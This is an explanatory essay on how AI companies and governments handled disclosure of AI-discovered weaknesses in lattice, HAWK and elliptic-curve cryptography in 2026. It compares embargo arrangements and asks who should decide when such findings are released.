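Cryptographers normally want attacks published, because people come to trust an encryption method when it withstands them. In 2026, AI models began finding such attacks, and the companies running the models had to decide whom to tell first.

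Anthropic's first well-known case concerned HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that no one yet relied on. Anthropic sent its attack to HAWK's designers in June and released it on July 28, at the same time as a notice on a public mailing list run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that sets US civilian encryption standards. The designers had four to eight weeks to check the attack before its release, and they withdrew HAWK 17 hours after it.

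The November results concerned two methods already in use. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are NIST standards that are meant to resist quantum computers, and both depend on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. An unreleased Claude model found a quantum algorithm for some of these problems. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm's running time, for a fixed number of components, grows roughly as

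n^(log n)

where n is the size of each component of the lattice. The table compares this growth with exponential growth. It leaves out constants that make the real attack far more expensive than these numbers suggest.

| n | n^(log₂ n) | 2^n |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^64 | 2^256 |
| 512 | 2^81 | 2^512 |
| 1,024 | 2^100 | 2^1,024 |

Making the components larger would therefore add much less security than cryptographers had believed. But the standards keep n at 256 and gain security by adding components. With the constants included, the attack needs far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations against even the standards' weakest versions, which makes it much less efficient than older attacks that are already hopeless. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the other three papers support the security of lattice systems.

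The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) is a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and companies. According to its website, it advises on how to disclose a break and communicate with those affected. Several members received Anthropic's results on November 16. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, adds that the US government received drafts the same day. Anthropic published the papers on November 30, and CIRG published its assessment with them. Three days later, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

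Outside experts therefore had the results 14 days before the public did. The full delay from discovery to publication was longer, but its length is unknown because these accounts begin when drafts were shared.

Anthropic had planned an even shorter wait. Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), an AI-written summary of an interview, reports that the company first aimed for November 25, then moved the date to November 27 because of Thanksgiving and finally to November 30. Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, said that about 20 lattice specialists had met at MIT before Anthropic sent out roughly 26 results. Before publication, Anthropic lowered its estimate of the operations the attack requires from about 2^10,000 to 2^1,000. The public therefore got a much better estimate than the first one, along with an independent opinion on what it meant.

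The delay also allowed rumors to spread that an AI company had broken RSA, an older cryptographic method that protects much of the internet. On November 30, Germany's cybersecurity agency said it was examining the claim (Tangermann, 2026, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*). Drake blamed the rumors on accidental leaks from a review group that was too large and used ordinary workplace chat. A smaller group would leak less but might miss an error. CIRG had also made the rumors worse by posting a page that promised a "forthcoming statement" without naming its subject.

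For AI safety, the arrangement's main attraction is speed. Two weeks is half the time METR needed for its investigation at OpenAI. But the cryptographers had an easier task, because they could judge a mathematical argument from the papers alone and a computer could check the proofs. A panel assessing a claim about an unreleased model would need access to the model, which the company would control. CIRG also depended on Anthropic's willingness to share, and had no agreed right to publish if Anthropic had changed its mind. Drake said the organizers hope to turn the group into an independent nonprofit, which would help only if companies promised in advance to send it their results.

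### The cryptography findings that remain secret

Two days after the lattice papers appeared, US officials revealed that AI companies had privately disclosed other discoveries. The officials said these affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). On December 5 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and gave no date for releasing either.

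According to Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, sources told the New York Times that the weakness affects elliptic curve cryptography, which secures web browsing, messaging and banking apps. Anthropic had reportedly known since at least October, and OpenAI replicated the finding in November. If so, at least a month passed before the public heard that any weakness existed.

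The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, may want such secrecy to become routine. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the agency's request, and that Anthropic had done so since October. The agency was considering security clearances for people who do such sensitive work, and a right to see significant code-breaking results first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) said the arrangement resembled "a secret regulatory regime", but he called the government's handling of the problem smart.

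The case for secrecy is stronger here than for an ordinary software flaw because no single company can repair a weakness in the mathematics. Every organization that uses the method has to replace it, and Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 to do so. The 90-day disclosure deadline used in software security would run out before most users were safe. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the work and build on it.

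Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, objects that the government won't say which methods are affected and that the experts who know are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy. He worries that frightened organizations will rush to replace their encryption and knock important systems offline. The silence has also achieved little, because attackers can read what others have posted about the affected method. Within days, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had worked out a likely target from the list of methods that the NSA told its users to remove, and the security writer Bruce Schneier had named one from a source. Naming the method officially would have done little more harm and would have shown organizations which systems to replace first.

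Secrecy about the technique itself may not last long either. One of Reuters' sources said that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that is right, and Anthropic made the discovery in October, Chinese models could be capable of the same discovery around January 2027, months before Anthropic and OpenAI finish replacing their own encryption. A capable model would still have to search in the right place, but anyone who has read the public warnings knows there is something to find. The same source said Anthropic had already lost nearly two months of research to the pause, time it could have spent looking for other weaknesses.

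### Google's proof without a method

On March 31, 2026, Google announced that its researchers had found a way for a future quantum computer to break 256-bit elliptic curve cryptography with fewer resources than earlier methods needed. *The Proof They Couldn't Publish*, a blog post, explains that they withheld the quantum circuit (a list of operations for the computer) and released a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing why. Anyone could verify that Google had a working circuit without seeing it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted that nobody had announced a mathematical result this way before.

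Google's proof showed that the hidden circuit existed, so defenders could plan for it without having to trust the company. This goes further than Anthropic's hashes for software flaws, which don't show that the hidden text is correct. Anthropic and OpenAI have offered no public proof like Google's for the weaknesses they found later in the year.

The method stayed hidden for about nine weeks. Outside researchers had worked it out by June 2, according to EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google’s Hidden Shor Optimization*. Google had told them that a large improvement existed, which is useful to anyone deciding where to search, as the Navier–Stokes rumor was to OpenAI. A zero-knowledge proof therefore protects a method only until others reconstruct it, and may help them do so sooner.

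In AI safety, the technique would suit claims that a computer can check exactly. A researcher might prove that a prompt they keep secret makes a particular public model produce a particular string of text. Proving a computation this way takes far more computing than running it, so it could be impractical for a large model. For a closed model, the company would also have to cooperate. A proof also can't establish whether an answer is dangerous, because that takes judgment. For most jailbreaks, letting a trusted outsider try the prompt and report the result would take fewer resources.

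### Who decides, and when the restriction ends

| Rule or case | Who decides | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|
| Bermuda, 1996 | Funders | Preferably within 24 hours |
| Fort Lauderdale, 2003 | Data producers, by custom | When they publish, with no deadline |
| ENCODE | The project's policy | Nine months after release |
| H5N1 papers, 2011 | Authors and journals, on a board's advice | No date set; the board reversed itself after about three months |
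| H5N1 research pause, 2012 | The researchers | Planned for 60 days, lasted 369 |
| Lattice papers, 2026 | Anthropic | A planned date, which slipped by five days |
| Google's hidden circuit, 2026 | Google | No date known; outsiders worked it out in about nine weeks |
| Elliptic curve weakness, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, in consultation with the US government | No date given |

Most of the restrictions with an end date ended close to it. The clear exception was the H5N1 research pause, which its organizers kept extending because they had set an end date but were waiting for governments to write safety rules. When a restriction depends on an event, the people who impose it should name the event and set a date on which someone must justify continuing it.

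Naming a decision-maker matters most when the one named has no stake in the decision. The genome funders wanted the data released and gained nothing from delay, and the influenza board had no papers of its own in the dispute. The NSA is advising on secrecy in the elliptic curve case, but part of its job is to break other countries' codes, so it could benefit if the weakness stays unrepaired abroad. Its public call for everyone to change their encryption is evidence that it isn't simply keeping the weakness for its own use. Still, an agency with no code-breaking mission, such as NIST, would be a more credible choice to decide when to release the details, and it could start by publishing the date of its first review.
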